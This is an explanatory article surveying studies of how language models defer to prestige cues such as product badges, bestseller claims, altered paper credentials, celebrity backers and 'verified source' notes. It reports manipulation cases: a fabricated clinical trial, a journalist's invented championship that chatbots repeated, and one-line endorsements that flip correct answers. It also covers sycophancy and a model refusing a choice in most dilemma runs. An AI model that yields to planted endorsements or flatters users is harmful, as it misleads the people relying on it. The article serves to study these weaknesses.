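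They then estimated what each label would do to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Model | Neither label | "Overall Pick" | "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 42.6% | 7.9% |

The "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 2.9 for Claude, 2.2 for GPT-4.1 and 6.7 for Gemini. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, better products can't explain the difference. The badge would offset a price increase of 92% for Claude, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini.

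All three models therefore treated an endorsement and an advertisement very differently. The experiment suggests that models discount a paid placement when a label such as "Sponsored" discloses the payment. A vanity award hides the payment, and the experiment does not show whether models would suspect it behind an unfamiliar award. An author can also type "award-winning" into a biography without anyone's permission, whereas a real shop controls its own badges.

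In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested labels that identify who endorsed a product. They gave 17 models 50 pairs of products from a simulated shop and added one of ten sentences to one product in each pair. The sentences included claims that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, the *New York Times*'s product-review site, that leading experts in the field recommended it, that it was a best seller, and that it came with a free second item.

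Averaged across the models, the Wirecutter sentence had the largest effect, followed by the free item and the bestseller claim. A recommendation from unnamed experts had less effect. The Wirecutter sentence also used stronger wording ("top pick" rather than "recommended"), but the result fits the idea that a recommendation has more influence when it names a recognisable judge. If the same is true of books, naming a famous prize should influence a model more than the words "award-winning" alone.

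Cherep and colleagues tested how ten sentences, including a bestseller claim, affected models' choices between two products. When the products had the same rating and price, the sentences changed GPT-4o's probability of choosing a product by an average of 62 percentage points and GPT-5's by 53. They had no effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always chose the product it saw first. The paper reports only the average effect of all ten sentences on each model, so these figures don't measure the effect of the bestseller claim alone.

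The labels usually mattered less when the products differed in other ways. With the original ratings and prices, the sentences moved GPT-5 by only 13 points, while a higher rating moved it by 62. This is roughly appropriate, because a label should have the most influence when there is little other information. However, Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality, so GPT-5 may have relied on a different doubtful signal instead.

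Thirty people also chose between the original pairs, and the added sentences shifted their choices by 9.9 points on average. Cherep and colleagues emphasise that models are generally more sensitive than people, which is true on average across all the cues they studied. But for the added sentences alone, eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people and nine less strongly.

The weight models gave to recommendations also depended heavily on what they were told about the user. In tests on six models, telling them that the user didn't trust experts nearly eliminated the recommendations' effect. When told that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the models followed them almost every time, with little regard for price or ratings.

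### What a bestseller claim is worth

Counting how often a model chooses a labelled product can't show which of two labels is stronger if both make the model choose the product every time. Buecheler and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect of labels in money. They began with two closely matched products at the same price and added a sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's value to the seller.

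These are the results for headphones:

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |

For GPT-4o, the first of the two bestseller claims was worth about $17 on a pair of headphones costing $130, while a neutral sentence was worth about 2% of the price. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose products with either sentence nearly every time, so counting its choices would not have shown this difference.

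The table doesn't isolate the effect of the word "best-selling", because the stronger sentences also mention more customers. It also doesn't show that expert recommendations had little effect on Claude, because a model that is very sensitive to price will switch products after a small increase even if it favors the recommended one. At equal prices, every model in the comparison chose the expert-recommended headphones at least 75% of the time. The percentages are rough, since each condition used only six pairs of products. For the claim about 10,000 customers, the estimates for individual pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%.

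Experts in the wrong field had much less influence. When Buecheler and colleagues put "recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine, the phrase was worth 1.9% to GPT-4o, compared with 21.6% for experts in the right field. They also tested Jev, a model that returns the probability of each choice instead of writing text. In 144 trials at equal prices, Jev never chose the coffee machine recommended by audio experts.

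This is encouraging for books, where prizes are often for work in an unrelated field. A model that dismisses audio experts' opinions of a coffee machine might also dismiss a fiction jury's prize when judging a book on arthritis. But "prize-winning author" leaves out what the prize was for, while the sentence about the coffee machine included the experts' field.

Buecheler and colleagues also combined labels of different kinds, using weaker versions so that the choices didn't reach 100%. They found no sign that one label changed the effect of another on the log-odds scale, where adding effects is the same as multiplying odds. GPT-4o therefore combined popularity and expert approval roughly as Bayes' rule would combine two independent pieces of evidence.

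That could be reasonable for headphones but would be a mistake for a book that became a bestseller because it won a prize. With only six product pairs, the test could have missed a moderate tendency to discount the second label. Nobody seems to have tested labels that share a cause.

Sellers can also invent evidence for a product rather than just praise it. Chu and Hou had models choose between a fictional skincare brand and a well-known one with identical specifications. Models chose the fictional brand 50% to 73% of the time when its description claimed authority or customer approval, but only 10% to 13% of the time when it used sales pressure, such as warnings about limited stock. The strongest authority text mentioned an award alongside other claims, so the award's own effect is unknown.

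One of the successful claims was a made-up clinical trial with 120 participants. A real trial of that kind would deserve more weight than a brand name, so the main fault is accepting a seller's unverified claim that the trial exists. The models had only the descriptions, but a chatbot that can search could look for the trial, just as it could look up an award.

### Ten papers with changed credentials

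Research papers resemble books more than headphones do, because people read them for their claims. The most detailed evidence comes from *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,250 computer science papers on 25 topics and wrote 250 research questions. For each question, they gave a model ten papers and asked it to recommend the one that best addressed the question.

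Every paper came with its title, abstract and year, along with several prestige signals: where it had appeared, how often other researchers had cited it, and the authors' names, institutions and h-indices. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Jinadu and colleagues kept the titles and abstracts fixed and showed each set of papers in three conditions:

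- **Original:** every paper had its true credentials.
- **Swapped:** high-ranking and low-ranking papers exchanged credentials.
- **Boosted:** middle-ranking papers received invented elite credentials.

One question was about analysing product reviews with conflicting opinions. The swapped condition exchanged the credentials of a paper from NAACL, a leading language-technology conference, with those of a paper from a much less prestigious publication. The NAACL paper's citations fell from 767 to 60, and its best-known author's h-index fell from 167 to 7. In the boosted condition, another paper's citations rose from 22 to 110, and its authors' highest h-index rose from 4 to 77.

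Jinadu and colleagues tested eight models and obtained 17,898 usable answers. The order of the papers stayed the same across the three conditions, so a change in order couldn't explain a change in the answer. On average, 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swap and 21.7% changed after the boost. These flip rates differed greatly between models:

| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after boost |
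|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |

The averages include runs in which the prompt included an instruction to ignore prestige. With a neutral prompt, the flip rate after the swap was 44.2%.

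Prestige probably didn't cause all of the changes counted in the 39.2%. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can recommend different papers when asked the same question twice. Jinadu and colleagues used the models' default settings, which usually allow this randomness, and they report no test that simply repeated the original condition.

But randomness can't easily explain which papers gained and lost recommendations. The highest-ranking papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their true credentials, but only 32.5% after the swap. The lowest-ranking papers' share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random changes would mostly have cancelled out and left these shares about the same. So the credentials must have changed at least about 20% of the recommendations, and possibly as many as 39%.

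The evidence that the boost helps is weaker. Middle-ranking papers received 20.8% of recommendations before the boost and 22.8% after. Models chose the boosted papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose them slightly less often than chance. The boost seems to have helped papers little with these models, even though more than 11% of their answers changed.

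Jinadu and colleagues also checked whether the changes favoured papers with more prestige. After the boost, 68.2% did. After the swap, only 40.9% did, although we might expect well over half if models simply followed prestige. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that the swap scrambled the whole ranking and scattered the changes across the ten papers. Recommendations also moved away from the papers that lost their credentials, which is easier to interpret and shows that prestige mattered.

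Flip rates after the swap also varied by topic, from 15.7% for attention mechanisms (a central part of modern language models) to 57.8% for text summarisation. One possible reason is that models recognise some famous papers from their titles. A model that has learned where a paper really appeared may give less weight to a false label. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the same could happen with a well-known book.

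Jinadu and colleagues call any change in response to credentials a bias, because the models had to find the paper that best addressed a question. That is fair for judging relevance, since a title and abstract usually make clear what a paper is about. They show much less about whether the experiments were sound. Reviewers at a leading conference have read the full paper, so their decision is some evidence of quality that the abstract doesn't provide. It therefore makes more sense for a model to consider the conference when a user asks which paper to believe than when the user asks which paper is on the right subject.

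### Which scholarly signals mattered

To find out which credentials had the most influence, Jinadu and colleagues ran a separate pilot with three small models. They showed each model ten entries with the same title and abstract but different credentials. Apart from the order of the entries, the credentials were the only thing that could distinguish them. From 15,000 observations, they estimated how strongly each signal predicted the model's choice, and they used the results to calculate an authority score:

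authority score = 0.35 × venue + 0.29 × median h-index + 0.19 × highest h-index + 0.14 × citations + 0.03 × affiliation

"Venue" is the journal or conference, and "affiliation" is the author's university or company. Each signal runs from 0 to 1 within its topic. The weights are shares of the signals' combined importance, so a weight of 0.35 for venue doesn't mean that venue decided 35% of the recommendations. Together, the five signals predicted the choices only weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.033, where 0 would mean they didn't improve the predictions at all. Something else, perhaps the order of the entries, must have influenced most of the choices.

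The tiny weight for affiliation is surprising, because other researchers have found that institutions matter a great deal. *Prestige over Merit*, by Howell and colleagues (2025), describes a simulation of peer review in which models played editors and reviewers. The researchers took good manuscripts from the physical, biological and social sciences and randomly varied the authors' institutions, gender and race. The models were significantly more likely to reject the same paper when it appeared to come from a less prestigious institution.

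In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, the models looked for the most relevant of ten papers, while in *Prestige over Merit* they judged whether a paper was good enough to publish. An institution's name gives almost no information about what a paper covers, but a reader might take it as a sign of how carefully the authors worked.

The available signals also differed. A submitted manuscript has no journal or citations yet, so affiliation is one of the few marks of standing a reviewer could see. In the pilot, affiliation appeared alongside four other signals. If researchers at famous universities also tend to publish in leading venues and have high h-indices, the university's name adds little information beyond those signals.

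A yes-or-no decision can also magnify a small preference. The models in *Prestige over Merit* rated the quality of the two groups of papers only modestly differently, but rejected one group far more often than the other. Suppose a journal rejects every paper that scores below 7 out of 10, and many papers score exactly 7. Taking a tenth of a point off each of those papers would get them all rejected.

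The models may be another reason for the different results. The pilot used only Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small and date from 2024 or earlier. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested paper review with much stronger models and labels such as "Affiliation: Google DeepMind/MIT/Nobel Lab". Such labels reduced accuracy in every model, by up to 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. A separate line naming an elite institution is also more conspicuous than a university's name in a list of authors. The weight of 0.03 therefore probably shouldn't be applied to other models or layouts.

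### A famous backer

Praise from a famous person can work like an award, particularly on a book cover. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. They asked a language model, in the role of an investor, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Then they added a sentence saying that a named person backed one of them. The backer was the investor Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, or Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors, who served as the unknown name.

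The model's answer was 12.7 percentage points more favourable with Thiel's backing than with Kazemi's, and 13.2 points more favourable with Musk's. Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, since the backer's fame improved the model's assessment of an identically worded plan.

But the question was which business was more likely to succeed, and an experienced investor's backing is evidence about that. Investors choose among many companies, and their money and contacts can help the ones they choose. If the model would otherwise have given the business a 50% chance of being the better bet, a rise of 12.7 points would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which doesn't seem absurd for a successful investor. The same rise would be harder to defend if the question had been how clearly the plan was written.

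The experiment is also small, with one pair of business models and 20 answers for each name. The unknown name suggests a different national background from the famous ones, so they differ in more than fame. The reported comparison also has no version without a backer. Other changes to the prompt mattered just as much. When the model answered as the company's founder instead of an investor, its answers moved by 15.8 points, and one rewording of the question moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with other wordings.

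For books, it matters most who selected whom. An investor risks money on a business, but a celebrity who praises a diet book may risk almost nothing. In their sentence, Camuffo and colleagues said only that the person "backs" the business, and the model could not check even that.

### Applying these results to books

The size of these effects doesn't carry over directly to books. A model can reasonably use a weak label to choose between two nearly identical products every time, but someone who asks whether vitamin D tablets prevent colds needs to know how confident to be. If the model treats a slight reason to prefer one book as a strong reason to believe it, its answer will sound much too certain.

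The invented prize from earlier, which was four times as common on reliable books as on unreliable ones, justified about 66% confidence in the prizewinner's side of a factual dispute. By comparison, the "Overall Pick" badge multiplied Gemini 2.5 Flash's odds of a purchase by 6.7. If Gemini gave the prize the same weight in an evenly balanced dispute, it would be 87% confident. Nobody has shown that Gemini would do this, but a sensible shopping habit could be a poor way to judge claims.

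Two of the patterns seem more likely to carry over. Models can respond strongly to a single line of text when two options otherwise look alike, as they often do when a chatbot has only two short excerpts. Models also respond to what a label says, not just its presence, as the example of the audio experts and the coffee machine showed. A selective prize for accuracy in medical writing might therefore influence a model more than an unrelated prize, if the text says what the prize was for.

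It is much harder to predict how a model would treat a vanity award, because none of these experiments used a real award with a poor reputation or an invented one with a plausible name. A model might ignore an unfamiliar award, or it might rate the source more highly because of the word "award".

### An invented championship

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had easily got an invented honour into chatbots' answers. He spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a championship in South Dakota that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking, but Claude wasn't.

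This was a stunt, not a controlled experiment, and it involved a different kind of mistake. The chatbots repeated the honour itself, whereas the shopping and research experiments measured how an honour affected what the models chose. Germain had also picked a subject nobody else had written about, so even a chatbot that preferred established newspapers would have found none that contradicted him.

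Obscure book awards can create a similar situation, since every page that a chatbot finds about one may repeat the organiser's own description.

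## Why models defer to prestige

Models often favour some names and labels over others even when the text is the same. They may have learned in training that certain names tend to go with good answers, or they may use the names to infer information that the text leaves out. They may also tend to accept an answer because an authority has endorsed it. All three explanations could be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about awards. A model that only uses a prize to fill in missing information should give it little weight after reading the evidence, while a model that defers to endorsements might follow the prize even when it could answer correctly without it.

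### Names that went with better results

Most of the experiments described so far gave models a fixed set of texts to choose from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song and colleagues let 12 models run their own searches, using 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. For each request, the model wrote a query, received up to 10 results with their web addresses, and either chose one or more of them or searched again. A separate model, which couldn't see the addresses or source names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met.

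Song and colleagues then compared results from different sources that met the same requirements. They reran every list in each rotation, so that every result appeared once in every position. They used these comparisons to calculate a preference score for each source. A score of +10 means the model would choose the source's results 10 percentage points more often than those of an average source.

For the four most common sources in each of the three areas, the models had a clear preference in 110 of 144 cases. The median score was +15 for the sources they preferred and −18 for those they avoided. The models largely agreed with one another, and only 2 of the 12 sources were preferred by some models and avoided by others. The type of shop doesn't explain the pattern, since all 12 models preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Within the Qwen and Llama families,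 the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones.

These preferences could outweigh what the user had asked for. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met the same requirements as the other plus one more, and counted the cases where the model chose only one of the two:

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Model chose the worse result |
|---|---|---|
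| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The percentages are medians across models and areas. An unpopular source hurt a good result more than a popular source helped a bad one.

The names may not have caused the whole gap between 68% and 2%, because real search results differ in many ways that a list of requirements doesn't capture. Song and colleagues also tested the names directly. When they hid the sources' names and web addresses, the scores of preferred sources fell by 5.8 points on average and those of avoided sources rose by 5.9. Most of this change came from the web address. They also swapped the names and addresses of two results and left the rest of the text alone. All 12 models chose the same text more often under the preferred name. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for research papers, and 3 to 24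 for hotels, though some of the hotel differences could be due to chance.

### Creating a preference in training

Song and colleagues tried to create a preference for a name from scratch, to find out how a model might come to have one. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, with one response in each pair marked as better. The training makes the model more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the other.

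The experiment had five steps:

1. Song and colleagues took real products that a search had found for shopping requests and removed the original shops' names.
2. They invented three pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and made one shop in each pair the target.
3. They built training pairs from two products, one from each shop. The response marked as better always chose the product that met the request better, whichever shop sold it.
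4. They put the target's name on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs, and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs in each version.
5. They tested the models on new pairs of products that met the request equally well.

The models chose the target shop about half the time both before training and after the 50% version. They chose it in 70% to 75% of the tests after the 80% version and in 25% to 29% after the 20% version.

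Training rewarded the models for meeting the request, regardless of which shop they chose. Because the shop's name happened to predict which product would meet the request, the models learned to use it as a shortcut, and they kept using it even when it predicted nothing.

Using such a shortcut to break a tie can be reasonable, but letting the name outweigh evidence that the model can see is a mistake. The training experiment didn't test for this mistake, because its final pairs were all ties, but the 68% figure from real searches suggests that it happens.

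Awards could become a shortcut in the same way. Suppose that answers based on prizewinning books were usually better in a model's training because the books were more accurate. The model might learn to favour the phrase "award-winning" itself, and then favour a book with a vanity award too. Nobody has tested this, but the invented shops example shows that a model can rely on a label solely because of what it used to appear beside.

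The experiment shows that training can create a preference, but not that real preferences arose this way. The trained models were also small, at 8 or 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Song and colleagues did find that real sources whose results met users' requirements well tended to have higher preference scores, as we would expect if models had learned from a similar pattern. Balanced training on real shop names could also weaken an existing preference for Amazon.

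Khan and colleagues found another sign that the later stages of training affect which sources a model prefers. Two of their 12 models were built on the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but had markedly different source preferences. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning produced by its own R1 model.

The simplest version of the learning explanation is that models favour an outlet because its name often appears near words of praise. Khan and colleagues tested this by searching ten large collections of training text for documents that contained a news outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", which they used in their questions to the models. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase in many documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it in few and ranked high.

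This rules out only a crude form of learning. A model could still have learned an outlet's reputation from what the documents said about it, which a word count would miss. A document that accuses an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it for upholding them, so a high count could come from criticism. Khan and colleagues also searched for just one phrase, and they say they did not trace where the preferences come from.

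### Guessing what the text leaves out

Some of the preference comes from what models assume when a detail is missing. Song and colleagues noticed that when a user wanted a product below a certain price and the search result didn't list a price, models sometimes justified choosing a shop they preferred by reasoning in their explanations that it usually had low prices.

They tested this on five models with pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. In one version, they listed the same price in both descriptions, low enough to satisfy the user. In another, they left out the price but told the model that the avoided shop usually sold cheap products.

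| Model | Chose the preferred shop | With the same price added to both | When told the other shop was cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 73.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 51.7% |

A model with no preference would choose each shop half the time. Measured against that baseline, adding the price removed about three quarters of Tulu's preference and half of Llama-3.1's, but only about 6% of Qwen3.5's. The three newer models changed the least. Their preference may have come from assumptions about something else, such as delivery or returns, or from reasons unrelated to missing information.

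The result in the last column is harder to interpret because telling a model that the other shop is cheap might correct a false assumption, but it also gives the model a new reason to choose that shop. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this counteracts the preference without removing its cause. They also tried telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with the price, which changed the choices by less than 1.5 points. Khan and colleagues had similarly little success when they told models not to favour any news outlet.

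It is often reasonable to use what we know about a source to fill in what it leaves out. If a shop charges less than its rivals, its name is evidence about a price that its page doesn't list. Guessing makes more sense when the model knows the shop well and can't easily look up the price.

The excerpts from the two vitamin D books leave a similar gap, since neither cites a trial. A chatbot might assume that the award-winning book is based on good trials because a jury would have checked. That would be a fair guess if the award were a selective prize for accuracy in medical writing, but a bad one if it were a vanity award.

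### Endorsements from students and physicians

Deference to endorsement is easiest to see when someone endorses an answer without giving reasons. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen and colleagues tested the effect of such endorsements on 11 open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They gave each model nine versions of every question. One version had no endorsement. In the other eight, a person at one of four levels of expertise endorsed an answer, which was correct in four versions and wrong in four. For medical questions, the endorsers were a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician.

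The models followed experts more than novices. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical set correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, 3.3 points when a third-year student did, 9.3 points when a resident did, and 35.6 points, to 18.7%, when a physician did. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose to 92.4%. The model also became more confident when it followed the physician to a wrong answer.

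An endorsement from someone of low status sometimes counted against an answer. On the same questions, two Gemma models became 8 to 9 points less accurate when a first-year student endorsed the correct answer. They seem to have treated the student's opinion as a reason to choose something else. If models react to labels in the same way, they could rate a book with an unimpressive label lower than one with no label.

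Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which normally write out their working before they answer, are about as easy to mislead as other models. Their method isn't a fair test of this because it kept the reasoning models from using their main advantage. They read each model's answer directly from the probabilities it gave to the options, without having it write anything. Without an endorsement, one of the reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, got only about 26% of the medical questions right, which is roughly what it would get by guessing among four options, and following a physician's endorsement is reasonable for a model that is guessing.

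How much weight a model should give an expert's answer depends on its confidence in its own. Suppose a physician answers 80% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly and spreads her mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. She is then 12 times as likely to choose an option when it is correct as when another option is correct. If a model gives its own answer a 60% chance and hers 20%, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of its own. Her endorsement shifts them to 4 to 1 in favour of hers, so the model should switch to her answer. If the model is instead 99% confident and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other options, its odds fall from about 300 to 1 to about 25 to 1, and it should keep its answer.

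### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions and kept those that each model got right without an endorsement. They then added a note saying that, according to "the verified source", a particular wrong answer was correct. The models wrote their answers freely instead of picking from a list.

| Model | Wrong answers without the endorsement | Correct answers that flipped after it |
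|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

In seven of the eight models, a one-sentence endorsement overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers. Missing information is a poor explanation, since the models had just answered the questions correctly. Models with better general knowledge weren't reliably more resistant either. Grok-4.20 made few mistakes without the endorsement, but with it, switched from correct to wrong answers more often than any other model.

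The exception, Gemini-3.1-Pro, almost never changed a correct answer. Kumar and Chopra could interpret only about 77% of its responses, so its figures cover a smaller share of the questions than the other models' do. But that share was nearly identical with and without the wrong endorsement, so the endorsement doesn't seem to have caused extra mistakes that went uncounted because the responses couldn't be interpreted. The result suggests that a capable model can resist this kind of endorsement, but it doesn't show whether Gemini would accept a correction from a reliable source.

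Mentioning a verified source affected Gemma-4's answers more than confident wording did. The model gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged suggestion and 21% of the time after a confident one. When a weakly worded note mentioned a verified source, the error rate rose to 66%, and more authoritative wording added only one percentage point. The model could not determine who had verified the source or how, and anyone can call a source "verified" or "award-winning".

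A note inside a retrieved document had less influence than one added directly to the question. Qwen3.5 answered wrongly 85% of the time with the direct note and 41% with the note in a document. For the other three models that Kumar and Chopra tested this way, the rate of wrong answers was 19 to 33 points lower with the document, but still above 55%. The document test is more relevant to awards, since they usually reach chatbots through retrieved pages. An award should also have less effect than these notes, because it praises a whole book, while the notes gave the exact answer to the question.

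### Sources and users

Language models also tend to agree with their users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Developers increasingly train models to resist it. If deference to sources were the same tendency, this training should reduce both.

Kumar and Chopra compared how models responded to the same wrong answer from a verified source and from a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of it. The source raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 points, while the user raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source raised the rate by 34.5 points and the user lowered it by 3.1. Gemma-4 and GPT-OSS also followed the source much more than the user. The difference was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

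One plausible explanation is that developers have taught these models to question users but trust the documents and search results they receive. Kumar and Chopra didn't test this, and the difference in wording between the two notes may also have contributed, since "pretty sure" sounds less certain than "verified". They did look for a difference inside the open-weight models.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. We can think of such a list as the position of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the point usually moves the same way when a prompt contains an endorsement, that movement is an activation direction. Kumar and Chopra calculated two of these:

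source direction = average activations when a source endorses the wrong answer − average activations with no endorsement

user direction = average activations when the user endorses the wrong answer − average activations with no endorsement

They could then remove a direction while the model was working. If h is the model's activations and v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the altered activations are:

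h′ = h − (h · v)v

The term h · v measures how far the activations point along v, and subtracting that part leaves everything else unchanged. If the model used the same internal process for sources and users, removing either direction should have had about the same effect on both. This table gives the change in how often each model accepted the wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from the user |
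|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user or source direction mainly affected agreement with that type of endorser. The separation was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. But removing the user direction had no effect on OLMo-3.1's agreement with sources. A method aimed at sycophancy would therefore leave most of the deference to sources in place in all three models.

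This is surprising because the two directions are almost the same. Their cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both consist mostly of a shared signal that somebody has endorsed an answer, plus a small part that depends on who endorsed it. They treat this as an interpretation, since they didn't isolate the shared signal.

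A second test supports it. Kumar and Chopra took the difference between the source and user activations, removed the part the two had in common, and added what was left to the activations for the words that identified the speaker, without changing the prompt. Pushing the activations from "source" towards "user" closed 55% to 61% of the gap between how often the models followed each. Pushing them the other way made the models follow the user more. The effect appeared in all three models and under three wordings.

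Gemma-4 was a different kind of exception from Gemini. It flipped 62.9% of its correct answers, but removing its fitted direction lowered its acceptance of wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%. The direction seems to register an endorsement without controlling how Gemma-4 responds. In OLMo-2, a direction that represents the model's general role as an assistant had as much effect as the source direction, so the two can't be told apart. Outsiders can't see the activations of closed models such as Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, so the internal evidence comes from three medium-sized models, and nobody knows whether it holds for the strongest ones.

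Mammen and colleagues found a connection between expert titles and expert writing style. They calculated a direction from correct answers written in expert or novice style, with no titles in the text. Subtracting this direction made models less likely to follow a physician to a wrong answer, even though the physician's endorsement was a single plain sentence. Models may therefore represent expert titles and expert prose similarly. If so, a health book written in confident technical language could gain some of the same trust as a book with a medical award.

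### Deferring when unsure

A model that weighed endorsements sensibly would rely on them most when it was least sure. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning models do this. When the researchers added statements that lent authority to wrong answers on ten-option exam questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 94% to 91% in mathematics, from 91% to 78% in chemistry, from 82% to 70% in psychology and from 69% to 52% in history.

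The largest drop came in its weakest subject and the smallest in its strongest, which fits the suggestion. The other reasoning model that Wang and colleagues tested, a smaller one based on Llama, doesn't fit. It lost only 2 points in chemistry, where its accuracy started at 40%, but 26 points in psychology, where it started at 71%. A subject's average accuracy is also a crude measure of how sure a model is about a particular question. Their direct evidence of doubt is DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about one chemistry question, in which a false citation led it to abandon a correct first judgement.

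Reasoning training didn't consistently reduce the models' loss of accuracy. In mathematics and chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 lost much less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, but in history and psychology the two lost about the same amount. The Llama-based reasoning model lost more than the ordinary Llama model in every subject except chemistry. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so they are a weak guide to current ones.

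Wang and colleagues also tested models on choosing the better of two responses instead of answering a factual question. On one set of pairs, citing an authority in support of the worse response raised the models' average accuracy from 66% to 74%. The researchers suggest that the citation made the models check more carefully, but average accuracy barely changed on the other three sets.

### When authority works in the other direction

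Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, argues that all of these explanations are too simple because they treat an endorsement as a weight that a model adds to one side. If they were right, a given piece of evidence would always help the person who had it, and its effect wouldn't depend on what other information the model had about that person.

Lee asked six models to decide which of two injured people should get the only sleeping bag after a disaster. Alex had a stiff hand and Riley had ringing in the ears. Some versions gave Alex a medical report, some made Alex a surgeon and Riley a nurse, and some did both. Llama 3.3 70B's choices over 200 runs of each version changed sharply:

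| What the model knew | Runs in which Riley got the sleeping bag |
|---|---|
| Injuries only | 2 |
| Alex has a medical report | 0 |
| Alex is a surgeon, Riley is a nurse | 167 |
| Both | 198 |

Llama therefore gave the sleeping bag to the nurse far more often than to the surgeon, and the surgeon's medical report made this more likely. It may have treated the nurse as more useful in a disaster, or the surgeon with an injured hand as no longer able to do much. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite interaction. Unusually, it also refused to choose in 194 of the 200 runs when Alex had a report but neither person had an occupation.

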